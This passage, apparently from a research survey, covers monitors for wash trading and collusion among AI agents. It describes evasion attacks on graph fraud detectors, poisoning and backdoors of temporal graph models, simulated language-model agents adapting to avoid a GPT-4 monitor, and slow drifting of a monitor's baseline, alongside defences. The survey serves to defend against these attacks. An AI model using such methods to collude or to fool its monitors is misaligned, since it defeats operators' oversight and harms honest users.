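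Wash traders have a harder time disguising how little capital they use. The two accounts that passed shares back and forth 90 times produced about 656,000 shares of volume in half an hour. They and a third account needed roughly \$14,500 to do it. If they had produced the same volume by betting against each other and waiting a day for the result, they would have needed \$656,000. Sirolly and colleagues suggest replacing the initial score with a measure of how much capital a trader ties up, and for how long, per share traded. Keeping a few shares back would do little to help traders evade it. The researchers haven't tested this version, and they leave it to future work to design a detector that still works after traders adapt.

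### What camouflage and fees cost

A ring can also mix its trades with honest ones. FRAUDAR's score ignores links to outsiders, but this one includes them, so mixing lowers it. If each account in a ring does a share $q$ of its volume with outsiders who score 0.4, its own score settles at

$$x = \frac{1 + 0.4q}{1 + q}$$

That is 0.95 when a tenth of the volume is with outsiders, and it falls to 0.8 only when half the volume is. The 10% limit on trading with unflagged accounts is much easier to exceed. Once more than a tenth of the ring's trades are with outsiders, the method may flag nothing in that market.

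A ring loses money when it trades with outsiders because it pays them slightly more for shares than they pay it. In one market, thousands of accounts bought shares at \$0.996 and sold them back at \$0.995. At that spread, a ring that traded a million shares, a tenth of them with outsiders, would lose about \$50. At a spread of one cent, it would lose \$500. The price could also change while the ring held the shares.

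The table compares seven of the 18 groups that Sirolly and colleagues identified. The losses per million shares are calculated from their totals.

| Group | Accounts | Gain or loss per million shares | Share flagged by the network score | Share flagged by the cycle search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zhongxin | 492 | −\$0.32 | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Fantasy | 514 | +\$12 | 94.4% | 5.7% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | +\$18 | 8.7% | 72.2% |
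| TenChar | 43,011 | −\$53 | 90.9% | 0.1% |
| Lander | 109,142 | −\$69 | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| monasa | 1,816 | −\$115 | 0.0% | 30.0% |
| 81chain | 1,823 | −\$230 | 56.0% | 18.8% |

The network score did worst on TwoTrade, monasa and 81chain. Monasa and 81chain had the highest losses per share of all 18 groups, which fits the idea that evasion is costly, although they may have lost money for other reasons. TwoTrade made a small profit. It moved shares around triangles of accounts, and when a triangle failed to close, some accounts were left with open positions and an initial score of zero, which lowered the whole group's scores. The cycle search caught most of TwoTrade's volume, so an exchange would benefit from running both methods.

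Even the highest of these losses is small, so camouflage alone doesn't make wash trading expensive. A trading fee has a larger effect, because the ring pays it on every trade, including those between its own accounts. At the 0.3% that IDEX and EtherDelta charged, the network of 1,028 accounts would have paid \$1.2 million instead of losing \$511. That is about \$1,500 per million shares, three times the cost of mixing at a one-cent spread. A fee won't deter traders who expect a larger reward, and the wash traders in Victor and Weintraud's data paid \$478,134 in fees. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) dates the start of Polymarket's fees to between January and March 2026, depending on the type of market, so wash trading there now probably costs more than these figures suggest.

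### Self-dealing in agents' payments

The best data on AI agents come from the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues studied. Fictitious payments accounted for 54% of the money, and almost all of them went from an account to itself. Three accounts made 27.1 million of these payments in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other.

A cycle search restricted to x402 payments would have missed many of the larger schemes. In one, an operator funded 337 accounts, which made 31.6 million payments to a single account. That account sent 98% of the money back to the operator by ordinary transfer. The x402 payments alone form a star, with money flowing only towards the centre. The loop appears only when the graph also includes the transfers that funded the accounts and returned the money.

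This operator's payments don't count as fictitious, because Ling and colleagues reserve that label for groups that send no money to outsiders. Only four groups met this standard. The standard avoids false accusations, but a group can escape the label by paying an outsider a few cents. The ratio of internal to external payments is harder to manipulate. One group made 8.9 million payments, of which 1,139 went to outsiders. To lower its ratio to, say, two to one, it would have to make millions of payments to outsiders.

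Timing gives weaker evidence. People who pay for advertised services tend to be active at certain hours, while the accounts behind fictitious payments are active at all hours. This difference separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.85. But honest agents may also work all night, and a script can easily copy a daily rhythm.

Self-dealing on x402 was cheap because the companies that relayed payments also covered the network's fees. The operator with 337 accounts spent only \$6,917 on its 31.6 million payments. On 1 January 2026, the largest relay company began charging for each payment, and daily payments fell by about 684,000. This began the largest lasting drop in the data. Some operators shut down their accounts within days of the change, so Ling and colleagues can't attribute the whole drop to the fee.

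None of this shows how many of the payers were AI agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorised transfer of the same currency. Ling and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only payments that passed through known relay companies, but a simple script can use these companies too. In *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), a blog post from the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, Hodge concludes that most x402 volume doesn't come from agents. That is a vendor's estimate, and weaker evidence than the payment records.

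Most of the self-dealing in these records also seems to be operators moving money among their own accounts. Agents that pay each other on their operator's orders may mislead the market, but they hide nothing from the operator. If agents with different owners colluded, they would have to divide the gains, which might create payments that a monitor could trace. But they could also compensate each other with favours, such as a good rating or a place in a later deal, which a graph of payments would not record.

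## Fraud gangs that add accounts to mislead a trained detector

Researchers who study wash trading write their detection rules by hand. A platform that has confirmed many cases of fraud can instead train a graph neural network on them. The network may learn patterns that nobody thought to write down, but a gang can search for accounts and links that change its output. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) simulates such gangs with an evasion attack called MonTi. The gang adds nodes around its members so that the trained detector classifies the members as honest users.

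### How fraud detectors treat neighbours

A plain GNN averages all of a node's neighbours, so fraudsters can look honest by linking to honest users. The three specialised detectors that Choi and colleagues attacked each change this averaging step.

CARE-GNN, which Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, ignores the neighbours that least resemble the node. A small network first gives every node a fraud score $g$ based only on the node's own features. The similarity of two nodes $v$ and $u$ is

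$$S(v,u) = 1 - |g(v) - g(u)|$$

CARE-GNN ranks a node's neighbours by their similarity to it and averages only the top share $p$. During training, it adjusts $p$ in small steps, depending on whether the neighbours have become more similar to the node on average. Each type of link, such as "same author" or "same product", has its own $p$.

PC-GNN also selects neighbours by a learned similarity, and it balances the training examples so that honest users, who far outnumber fraudsters, don't dominate training. *Label Information Enhanced Fraud Detection against Low Homophily in Graphs* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduces GAGA, which keeps every neighbour but sorts them into known fraudsters, known honest users and unknown users. GAGA averages each group separately and learns how much weight to give each average.

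For example, suppose every node has a single feature, a suspicion value from 0 to 1. A fraudster with a value of 0.8 has four neighbours: two known fraudsters at 0.9 and two known honest users at 0.1. The gang then links six new accounts to the fraudster, each with a value of 0.1.

| Detector | Neighbour average before | Neighbour average after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GNN | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| CARE-GNN, keeping the most similar half | 0.90 | 0.42 |
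| GAGA | Fraud 0.9, honest 0.1, unknown empty | Fraud 0.9, honest 0.1, unknown 0.1 |

CARE-GNN's filter fails in this example because it keeps a share of the neighbours, not a fixed number. When the neighbourhood grows from four to ten, the filter keeps five, and three of those have to be low-value accounts. GAGA's averages for known users don't change, because the new accounts have no labels yet. But Wang and colleagues point out that a node with very few labelled neighbours gains little from the grouping, since almost all its neighbours are in the unknown group. On a platform for AI agents with few confirmed cases of collusion, many nodes would have very few labelled neighbours.

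### What the simulated gang knows and controls

Choi and colleagues used three datasets, whose nodes are news stories, Yelp reviews and medical insurance claims, respectively. A gang is a set of related fraudulent nodes, such as fake stories that the same user shared, or fake reviews of one product from the same month. For the insurance data, the insurer's experts grouped the claims.

The gang knows the whole graph and some of the labels but can't inspect the detector, so it plans its additions using a surrogate model. In the main transfer test, the surrogate was a plain GNN.

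On average, a gang of about 12 fake stories could add 52 nodes and 2,356 links, a gang of about five fake reviews could add 25 nodes and 2,120 links, and a gang of five or six claims could add 19 nodes and 130 links. These additions are tiny compared with the graphs (52 nodes are 0.3% of the news data), but they amount to three to five new nodes for every node the gang wants to hide.

MonTi chooses the added nodes' features and links together. An added node's features can influence a gang member's score only through links, and whether a link helps depends on those features. A node that links to three members needs features that suit all three. Most earlier attacks chose the features and links in sequence, and many added one node at a time. MonTi processes the members, their neighbours and all the added nodes in a single network, and it can give some added nodes more links than others.

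### Missed fraud before and after the attack

The table shows the share of the gangs' nodes that each detector missed. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the net share of previously caught fraud that escaped after the attack.

| Data | Detector | Missed before | Missed after | Caught fraud that escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | CARE-GNN | 48% | 88% | 78% |
| News | PC-GNN | 56% | 89% | 76% |
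| News | GAGA | 22% | 41% | 25% |
| Reviews | CARE-GNN | 30% | 56% | 37% |
| Reviews | PC-GNN | 59% | 94% | 86% |
| Reviews | GAGA | 28% | 30% | 2% |
| Insurance claims | CARE-GNN | 16% | 19% | 3% |
| Insurance claims | PC-GNN | 16% | 20% | 4% |
| Insurance claims | GAGA | 16% | 27% | 14% |

GAGA was the most robust on news and reviews but the least robust on insurance claims, possibly because only 10% of the claims had labels for training, compared with 40% of the stories and reviews, so GAGA put more neighbours in its unknown group. Choi and colleagues suggest that the attack did less damage overall on the insurance dataset because a claim's features take only fixed values, which leaves an attacker fewer options.

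The gang sometimes did better with a plain GNN as its surrogate than with a copy of the detector's design. On reviews, CARE-GNN missed 56% of the fraud when the surrogate was a plain GNN but only 32% when it was another CARE-GNN. For PC-GNN the figures were 94% and 70%. Both detectors drop some neighbours, which may make it harder for MonTi to estimate how a small change would affect the score. GAGA showed the opposite pattern, missing 30% with the plain surrogate and 38% with its own type. Keeping the design secret would therefore not have protected CARE-GNN or PC-GNN on this dataset, and an operator that tested either one only against attacks built with a surrogate of the same design would have underestimated the risk.

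The attack barely affected results for other nodes. CARE-GNN's error rate on the other test nodes in the news data was 18.7% both before and after. An operator who monitored only the overall error rate would probably not have noticed that the detector had stopped catching one gang.

### Larger gangs and random additions

Choi and colleagues also grouped the news gangs by neighbourhood size, the number of nodes in the gang plus their direct neighbours. For neighbourhoods of up to 10 nodes, the attack raised the share that CARE-GNN missed from 48% to 59%. For those above 1,000 nodes, the attack raised that share from 55% to 99%. GAGA's miss rate rose from 16% to 28% in the smallest neighbourhoods and from 29% to 56% in the largest.

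Size alone may not explain the difference, because a gang's budget grew with its neighbourhood. Under the formula that Choi and colleagues used, each gang in the smallest group could add only one node with fewer than ten links, while each gang in the largest group could add at least 50 nodes. Even so, adding a single node let gangs in the smallest group hide a fifth of the fraud that CARE-GNN would otherwise have caught.

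Much of the damage didn't require careful planning. In a separate set of runs on the news data, CARE-GNN missed 89% of the gangs' stories under the full attack, 80% when the links were chosen at random, and 78% when the features were copied from random existing stories. GAGA missed 44% under the full attack and 39% with random links, but only 26% with copied features, close to the 22% it missed without any attack. Fooling GAGA therefore depended on features designed for the purpose.

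These runs replaced either the links or the features, never both, so they don't show what a completely random attack would achieve. They also didn't test choosing good features first and good links afterwards. The evidence that choosing them together matters comes from comparisons with older attacks. G-NIA, the strongest of these against CARE-GNN on the news data, raised CARE-GNN's misses to 61%, but it differs from MonTi in other ways too.

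### Where the test departs from a real platform

Some of the detectors were poor even before the attack. On the news data, PC-GNN missed more than half of the gangs' stories and misclassified 25% of the other test nodes, so few operators would have used it there. GAGA's rise from 22% to 41% is more worrying, because GAGA was a reasonable choice for that dataset. A plain GNN called GAT missed 11% before the attack and 94% when the gang used a surrogate of the same type.

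The gang also knew more than most real gangs would. It had the whole graph, and it apparently trained its surrogate on the same labelled examples used to train the detector. A seller in a private marketplace normally knows only its own contacts and whatever the platform publishes. A gang on a public blockchain or an open social site could reconstruct much more of the graph.

The gang also had unrealistic freedom in choosing links. In the review data, two reviews are linked if they have the same author, or if they give the same product the same star rating or appear in the same month. A real new review would automatically link to every review that matches it, but MonTi can choose each link. This freedom is more realistic for AI agents that can message anyone, at least if the monitor counts unanswered messages.

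The operator didn't retrain the detector or inspect the added nodes, and the results don't show whether the detector would have flagged those nodes themselves. A temporal graph might expose them, because 52 accounts that appear together and immediately form about 45 links each would stand out on a quiet site. A search for dense groups would be less useful on the news data, because the 12 stories and 52 added nodes would have at most 38 links per node among themselves, compared with 234 per node in the whole graph.

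If reviewers confirmed some of the added accounts as fake, GAGA could move them into its fraud group, where they would count against the gang. But if the operator assumed they were honest and retrained on them, adding them would become a poisoning attack.

### Defences from 2026

Choi and colleagues suggest training the detector on attacked graphs, a method called adversarial training. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on synthetic bank transfers. The launderers in this test knew everything about the detector and could reroute illicit payments among criminal accounts, but couldn't add accounts or payments. The researchers measured PR-AUC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and is more informative than AUROC when fraud is rare.

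PR-AUC fell by up to a fifth as the launderers rerouted more of their payments, but by less than 5% when they rerouted at most 5% of them. After adversarial training, the detector lost only about as much PR-AUC as one without it did when payments were rerouted at random. The training and the test used the same kind of attack, so the result doesn't show that the detector would resist added accounts.

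A defense can also improve a graph-based detector's performance under attack and still leave it worse than a detector that ignores the graph. *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* (Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim, 2026) models fraudsters who can add or delete links at assumed prices. Graph-based detectors did worse than their graph-free counterparts in 58 of 90 settings. On Yelp reviews, when links based on a common author were cheap to change, the attack cut an undefended GNN's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.04. Adversarial training raised the AUROC under attack to 0.68, but a network that used only the reviews' own features, and so was unaffected by changes to links, scored 0.84. CARE-GNN fell only from 0.85 to 0.77, although a stronger attack might lower that further.

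Nodes with few links are the easiest to disguise. If a detector averages over a node's links, adding one link to a node with 20 contributes only 1/21 of the new average, but adding one to a node with none determines the entire average. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim propose a gate that ignores a type of link for any node with fewer than a set number of links of that type. With a gate of ten, a new node would have to form ten links before any of them counted. In a simplified model, they prove that this works better than dropping the link type or reducing its weight for every node, provided that some nodes have no such links and the attacker can't add enough to reach the threshold.

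On real and simulated fraud data, the gate helped for only 2 of 17 link types. The prices were also assumed rather than measured. On a platform for AI agents, a gate based on messages would probably cost little to open, while one based on payments to independent sellers would cost more.

In *Feature-Context Consistency*, Bayram and Cordy (2026) check whether a node's features fit those of its neighbours. Their detector learns what fits from accounts that nobody has reported, so it needs no labelled fraud. Its AUROC was at least 0.96 against four attacks. In one, the fraudster linked to a clique of 50 decoys, and in another, to the ten most popular honest users.

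Bayram and Cordy set the detector's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, which would produce about 500 false alarms on the platform with 10,000 agents and 20 colluders. In the clique test, the decoys had nearly honest features but the fraudster did not, and the detector is designed to detect that mismatch. A gang that made its members and decoys resemble each other could be harder to catch.

Running several GNN detectors side by side may help less than an operator hopes. Tao, Wu and Jiang (2026), in *Evi-VN*, found that different GNNs tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. To address this, they add evidence from text, images and audio, which a gang can't change by adding links.

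### Whether language-model agents adapt by themselves

In the MonTi experiments, the researchers designed the attack, and the gang members were only nodes in a graph. In two simulations, language-model agents chose their own tactics. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), 100 malicious agents operated among 900 honest ones, spreading misinformation on a simulated social site or promoting fraudulent sellers in a simulated shop. The malicious agents shared notes on what had worked. Groups without a leader did more harm than groups whose leader assigned tasks.

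The platform banned agents that GPT-4 classified as malicious based on their action histories. After seeing accomplices banned, the surviving agents behaved more like ordinary users, and the share that GPT-4 caught gradually fell. Its accuracy dropped from 94.7% in the second round of checks to 91.3% in the tenth. The drop is more serious than it looks, because a detector that never flagged anyone would have started at 90%.

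Some of the decline may have come from the bans, which remove the easiest agents to detect first. But agents that couldn't reflect on their results did less harm and adapted less, which suggests that adaptation also played a part. The researchers had encouraged this adaptation by telling the agents to exploit weaknesses in the site and giving them a memory and a step for reviewing their tactics.

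*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng et al., 2025) simulated financial fraud by 10 malicious agents among 100 honest ones, using 28 types of scam. The malicious agents could post publicly, message their targets and, in most runs, coordinate in private. When they ran on DeepSeek-R1, they defrauded 41% of the honest agents with private coordination and 17% without it. More capable models generally defrauded more agents, so today's models might defraud more than the 2024 and 2025 models in the study.

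Coordination of this kind could leave traces in an interaction graph. Accomplices commented on 15% of the posts by DeepSeek-R1's malicious agents, and 41% of the honest agents had private contact with two or more malicious agents. However, the second figure is weak evidence of coordination. A quarter of the honest agents had no contact with any malicious agent. If the ten malicious agents had chosen their targets independently and at random from the rest, about 38% of all honest agents would still have had contact with two or more.

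The stronger evidence is that 12% had contact with at least four, compared with about 3% expected by chance. A monitor could look for this convergence, but it would need to allow for honest agents that receive many messages because they are popular.

The monitor in this study read agents' public posts and comments instead. It caught 74.5% of the malicious agents that ran on DeepSeek-V3 and flagged no honest ones. Banning the agents it flagged reduced the share of honest agents defrauded from 15% to 3%. The study had only 100 honest agents, so the true false-alarm rate could still be 1%.

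Ren and colleagues also report that the agents adapted to warnings. When the platform added warnings to private chats, the success rate of DeepSeek-V3's scams rose from 45.8% to 50%. The increase may be due to chance, because there seem to have been few conversations (11 successes in 24 would give 45.8%). The warnings still reduced the total number of victims.

The agents in both simulations had a fixed number of accounts and faced monitors that mainly read what they wrote or did, so neither study shows whether agents would add accounts to mislead a graph-based monitor. An operator that can copy its agents could easily add accounts, and the tests with random links suggest that even unplanned additions could weaken a detector like CARE-GNN. Planning an attack as effective as MonTi would also require data on other agents' contacts, so a platform can make such an attack harder by limiting how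 much of its interaction graph it publishes.

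## Poisoning the interaction history a detector learns from

The gangs in the MonTi experiments faced a detector that had finished training. If an operator keeps retraining its detector on recent traffic, the monitored agents can also influence what the detector learns, because they produce that traffic. Most research on such poisoning attacks studies models that predict who will contact whom next. It measures how much worse a poisoned model predicts overall, but colluders only need the detector to miss their own group.

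### How a temporal graph network predicts contacts

Rossi, Chamberlain and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Graph Networks for Deep Learning on Dynamic Graphs*, introduced TGN, which many of the later attacks use as a target. TGN gives every node a memory, a list of numbers that summarises the node's history and starts at zero. When agents $i$ and $j$ interact at time $t$, the model does the following:

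1. It builds an update $m_i(t)$ for agent $i$ from both agents' memories, the time since $i$ was last active, and any details of the interaction, such as the amount paid. It builds another for $j$.
2. A small neural network combines each update with the agent's old memory to produce a new one:

$$s_i(t) = \text{mem}\left(m_i(t),\, s_i(t^-)\right)$$

3. To make a prediction, the model combines an agent's memory with those of its past partners. This keeps the description of an agent current even if the agent has been silent for a while.
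4. From two such descriptions, it computes the probability $\hat{y}$ that the two agents will interact at a given time.

The model is trained on real interactions and on copies in which a random agent replaces one of the partners. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it assigns high probabilities to the real interactions and low probabilities to the altered ones. This requires no confirmed cases of collusion, which makes the method attractive for platforms that have few.

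The watched agents can affect such a model in two ways. Their past interactions shape its weights whenever the operator retrains it, and their current interactions change its memories, which keep updating after training ends. If the operator never retrains the model, the agents can still change its memories.

### How repeated collusion comes to look normal

A monitor can turn the prediction into an anomaly score by measuring how surprising each interaction is:

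$$a = -\log \hat{y}$$

Suppose a simple monitor uses the last 20 days of history to estimate the probability that F pays G today. It counts the days with a payment, adds 1, and divides by 22, so that the estimate is never exactly 0 or 1. The first payment has an estimated probability of 1/22 and a score of 3.1. If F then pays G every day, the score falls to 0.7 after 10 days and 0.05 after 20, because each payment raises the estimate for the next one, even though the payments are no more legitimate than before.

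TGN is much more sophisticated, but its training also treats every recorded interaction as normal. GUARDIAN, which flags messages it reconstructs poorly, learns from unlabelled conversations in a similar way. *One Class Learning on Temporal Graphs for Attack Detection* compared TGN with EdgeBank, a rule that records which pairs have been in contact. EdgeBank did better on simple attacks on industrial systems, but failed on more complex ones because it accepts any connection it has already stored.

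Prediction and anomaly detection also require a model to learn different things. Poštuvan, Grohnfeldt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning-Based Link Anomaly Detection in Continuous-Time Dynamic Graphs* that the usual training changes only the partner in its examples, so the model gets little practice at spotting a familiar pair that interacts at a strange time or for a strange amount. They improved detection by also changing the times and details of the training examples.

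A temporal model can learn to recognise collusion directly from labelled examples. In *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026), such a model correctly classified 99% of 100 simulated networks as containing an attacking group or not. But the simulation defined an attacking group as a particular pattern of six links formed within seven time steps, so a group that took longer to form the same links counted as normal.

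### Adding unlikely edges

In *Spear and Shield*, Lee, Lee and Shin (2023) presented T-SPEAR, a poisoning attack on models like TGN. The attacker can see the whole interaction record but not the model, so it trains its own TGN as a surrogate. It then adds false interactions to the record, within four limits that keep them inconspicuous:

- **Number:** the additions may not exceed a set share of the real interactions.
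- **Timing:** they follow the same distribution over time as the real ones.
- **Recent participants:** both ends of an added edge must have been active recently, because contact between long-dormant accounts would stand out.
- **Additions per node:** no node may receive more than a few at a time.

Within these limits, T-SPEAR adds the edges that the surrogate scores as least likely. These edges distort the memories of the nodes involved and train the model to treat implausible contacts as normal.

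Lee and colleagues measured the damage by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each real interaction, the model ranks the true partner against 100 random alternatives. It scores 100 if the true partner comes first, 50 if second, 33 if third and so on, and the MRR is the average score. The table shows TGN's results when the false edges amounted to 30% of the real ones. T-SHIELD is the defence that Lee and colleagues propose.

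| Data | No attack | Random additions | T-SPEAR | T-SPEAR against T-SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 76.1 |
| Online courses (MOOC) | 61.8 | 55.4 | 48.2 | 53.9 |
| Student messages (UCI) | 44.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.4 |
| Bitcoin traders' ratings | 48.3 | 48.0 | 45.2 | not given |

Across all four datasets and four models, T-SPEAR lowered the MRR by 18.9% on average. Random additions lowered it by 14.7%, more than three quarters as much. The attack also transferred to models that differ from the surrogate. On the course data, TGN's MRR fell by 22%, and those of JODIE, TGAT and DySAT fell by 39%, 21% and 22%. Keeping the model's design secret would have given little protection, as with the fraud detectors that MonTi attacked.

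Some of this damage may have occurred during testing, because Lee and colleagues also added false edges to the test period, and the models' memories absorbed them. An operator that retrained on a cleaned record might still have suffered part of the loss.

T-SHIELD filters the training data by removing edges that the model itself assigns a low probability, and it raises the threshold as training makes these probabilities more reliable. It also penalises abrupt changes in a node's description from one interaction to the next, which limits the effect of false edges that get past the filter. Filtering provided most of the benefit.

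In the paper's results, T-SHIELD's gain averaged 11.2% over nine settings, although the abstract gives that figure as the maximum. The largest gain was 27%, on Wikipedia, where T-SHIELD restored about four fifths of the lost MRR, compared with about two fifths on the course data. The filter distinguished false edges from real ones with an AUROC of 0.86 on Wikipedia, 0.67 on the course data and 0.62 on the student messages.

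T-SHIELD's filter works to the extent that false edges are less likely than real ones. It may remove an honest agent's first contact with a new customer, because that contact is also unlikely. It keeps the edges between members of a ring who have paid each other every day for months, because those edges are likely. T-SHIELD also has no proven limit on how much damage an attacker can do.

### Cheaper attacks and larger losses

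Two attacks from 2025 did more damage than T-SPEAR, partly because they also delete real edges. *LORETTA* (Pal, Bachina and colleagues, 2025) does not use the surrogate. It scores edges by simple measures of importance and replaces the most important ones with false ones, while keeping each node's number of contacts roughly the same. It ran up to ten times as fast as T-SPEAR. *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (Jeon, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the surrogate but concentrates on nodes that are gaining contacts quickly or that connect separate communities.

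| Attack | Changes to the record | What the attacker sees | Average loss of MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SPEAR | Adds edges | The whole record, including the test period | 18.9% |
| LoReTTA | Replaces edges | The training period | 29.5% |
| High-Impact Attack | Adds and deletes edges | The training period | 35.6% |

The averages cover different datasets, so they give only a rough ranking. In a direct comparison by Jeon and colleagues, T-SPEAR's average loss was 23.7%. On Wikipedia, the High-Impact Attack cut TGN's MRR from 80.5 to 46.3 and took 12 seconds to plan its changes, compared with 22 for T-SPEAR. These times exclude training the surrogate.

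LoReTTA also needs less knowledge. On Wikipedia, an attacker that saw 20% of the training data reduced TGN's MRR to between 57 and 63, depending on how it chose the edges. An attacker that saw 80% did no better, reducing MRR to between 58 and 67. Hiding part of the record may therefore protect less than an operator would expect.

Against LoReTTA, the T-SHIELD defence lowered TGN's MRR on Wikipedia further, to about 10. Only about 30% of the edges its filter removed were false, so it mostly discarded real data. If LoReTTA had replaced 30% of the edges, removing edges at random would have done as well. The drop is so steep that the filter's threshold may also have been badly set for this attack.

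Pal and colleagues' claim that the attack is undetectable is too strong. They base it on the finding that none of four anomaly detectors found the false edges with both precision and recall above 0.7. But on Wikipedia, every edge that a detector called F-FADE flagged was false, although it found only 15% to 30% of the false edges. That isn't enough to clean the record, but it is enough for an operator to know that someone had tampered with it and that retraining should wait.

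Colluding agents would find these attacks hard to copy. They can't delete other agents' payments from a ledger, which rules out LoReTTA and the edge-deleting half of the High-Impact Attack. A version of the High-Impact Attack that only added edges still reduced TGN's MRR on Wikipedia to 52.5. But these attacks add edges between any two nodes, and an agent can add edges only between itself and others.

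These attacks also require an unrealistic number of changes for a small ring. Jeon and colleagues list about 157,000 interactions among 9,000 nodes in the Wikipedia data. Even a 10% budget, at which T-SPEAR cut TGN's MRR to 71.0, would require about 15,700 false interactions. If 0.2% of the nodes were colluding, the same share as on the platform with 20 colluders among 10,000 agents, each of the 18 colluders would have to make about 870 false interactions. The average node has 35 interactions in total. An operator with thousands of copied agents could divide the false interactions among them, but these attacks use existing nodes, and the copies would be new.

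### Attacks on a model already in use

In *Practicable Black-box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs*, Li, Pang and Wang (2024) let an attacker submit altered histories to a trained model and observe its predictions. The attack worked best on a graph of contacts among 274 people, where 751 changes and 3,755 queries lowered one model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.975 to 0.742. Random changes lowered it to 0.808. On a Facebook graph, the attack lowered another model's score by only 0.01.

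Each change in these tests rewrote all ten past snapshots of the graph, which agents on a platform couldn't do. They would also struggle to make thousands of queries. If the monitor's only visible response is to suspend accounts, agents risk losing an account with every informative query. Probing would be much easier if the operator showed agents their own risk scores.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (*MemFreezing*, 2025) criticise earlier work for assuming that attackers know how the graph will develop. Their attacker knows the model's parameters but sees only the graph's past, and adds false events at a single moment. These events push the memories of well-connected nodes into a state that hardly responds to new information, and this state spreads to nodes that later interact with them.

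When the attack affected 5% of the nodes, TGN's accuracy on Wikipedia fell from 0.93 to 0.89 at first, then to 0.80 after 25 time steps and 0.75 after 50. An older attack did more immediate damage, cutting accuracy to 0.77, but its effect had disappeared by step 25. JODIE, whose memories fade over time, stopped getting worse after step 25. But in a collusion monitor, this fading also erases evidence of what a patient ring did months ago.

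Most of these studies test the prediction of ordinary links. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Zhao and Hassan, 2026) tests attacks on anomaly detectors, which search a company's network traffic for signs of an intruder. In eight combinations of detector and dataset, the detector caught some malicious connections for an attack to hide. Adding two edges hid all of them in three combinations, and adding up to 20 edges hid all of them in six.

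This evidence is closer to the colluders' situation, because the attacker wants the detector to miss particular edges and needs only a few additions. The method uses the detector's gradients (how its score responds to small changes), which normally requires access to the model. Even so, hiding a few chosen connections takes far less work than lowering a model's general performance, which involved 15,700 edges.

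Zhao and Hassan also built a simple control that scores each connection without a graph or temporal network. It ranked first on two of the four datasets, and it has no graph network for this attack to exploit. A simple detector may have its own weaknesses, but if one ran alongside a temporal model, an intruder would have to fool two different systems.

Tests against such deliberate attacks are still uncommon. For example, *MuTGN* (2026) introduces another anomaly detector for temporal graphs and tests it on shuffled and shifted timestamps, but the pairs whose timestamps change were chosen at random rather than by an adversary.

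### Making one group disappear

*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) distinguishes targeted attacks, which make a model misjudge a particular node, from non-targeted ones, which lower its overall performance. T-SPEAR, LoReTTA and the High-Impact Attack are all non-targeted, but such attacks could still help colluders indirectly. If a poisoned model gives many honest contacts high anomaly scores, the operator may raise the alarm threshold to keep alerts manageable, and the colluders' scores may then fall below it. However, a sudden rise in alerts would also give the operator a reason to investigate.

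A backdoor attack is more selective, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data that makes the model give a chosen answer wherever the pattern appears. *Dyn-Backdoor* (2021) does this for link prediction on dynamic graphs, and *Link-Backdoor* (2022) does it by adding fake nodes. As with MonTi, the model's average accuracy may not reveal the attack, since a backdoored model can perform normally on inputs without the pattern.

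Some colluders may want to change how a monitor assesses particular agents. The closest research is on trust prediction, where models use past ratings to estimate which users trust each other. In *TCHG* (2026), malicious users of the review site Epinions worked together to damage the standing of chosen targets. The attack was particularly effective where there was little history to contradict it. On a platform for AI agents, new agents would therefore be the easiest to discredit, and probably also the easiest to vouch for falsely.

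Poisoning doesn't always do much harm. *CAT* (2025) presents a trust model that lost at most 2.07% of its performance under attacks based on T-SPEAR and on false trust ratings. The paper attributes this partly to the limits that keep the attacks inconspicuous, which also weaken them. If that is right, an operator could reduce the harm from poisoning by enforcing such limits, for instance by capping how many new contacts an agent can make in a day, even when it can't identify the false edges.

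Pooling records from several companies could give attackers another way to poison the interaction history. To protect privacy, each company might add random noise to its data before reporting it, which makes individual reports hard to check. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Dynamic Graphs* (2026) describes attacks on statistics computed from such reports as largely unexplored.

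### Gradual drift and a frozen reference

Colluders may need only a simple attack if the monitor judges them against their own recent behaviour. Some detectors adapt in this way, such as *Adaptive-GraphSketch* (2025), which adjusts its alarm threshold using a moving average.

Suppose a monitor keeps a baseline $b$ for the amount each agent pays its regular partners in a week. At the end of the week, it updates the baseline with the actual amount $x$:

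$$b_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,b + 0.1\,x$$

Suppose a detector raises an alarm if an agent's weekly payments are more than twice its baseline. An agent with a baseline of 100 that suddenly pays 300 triggers an alarm. Paying 200 doesn't trigger one, and it raises the baseline to 110, so the agent can pay 220 the following week. An agent that always stays at the limit can increase its payments by 10% a week indefinitely. T-SHIELD would probably not prevent this, since no week brings an abrupt change.

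A frozen reference period stops the drift. If the baseline stays at its original value of 100, the agent can never pay more than 200 without an alarm. But honest agents change too. Suppose the typical honest agent starts at 100 and its payments grow by 2% a week, with enough variation between agents that 1% of them exceed 200 at the start. (The logarithms of their payments follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3.)

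| Weeks since the reference period | Limit with a weekly baseline | Limit with a frozen baseline | Honest agents flagged with a frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 1% |
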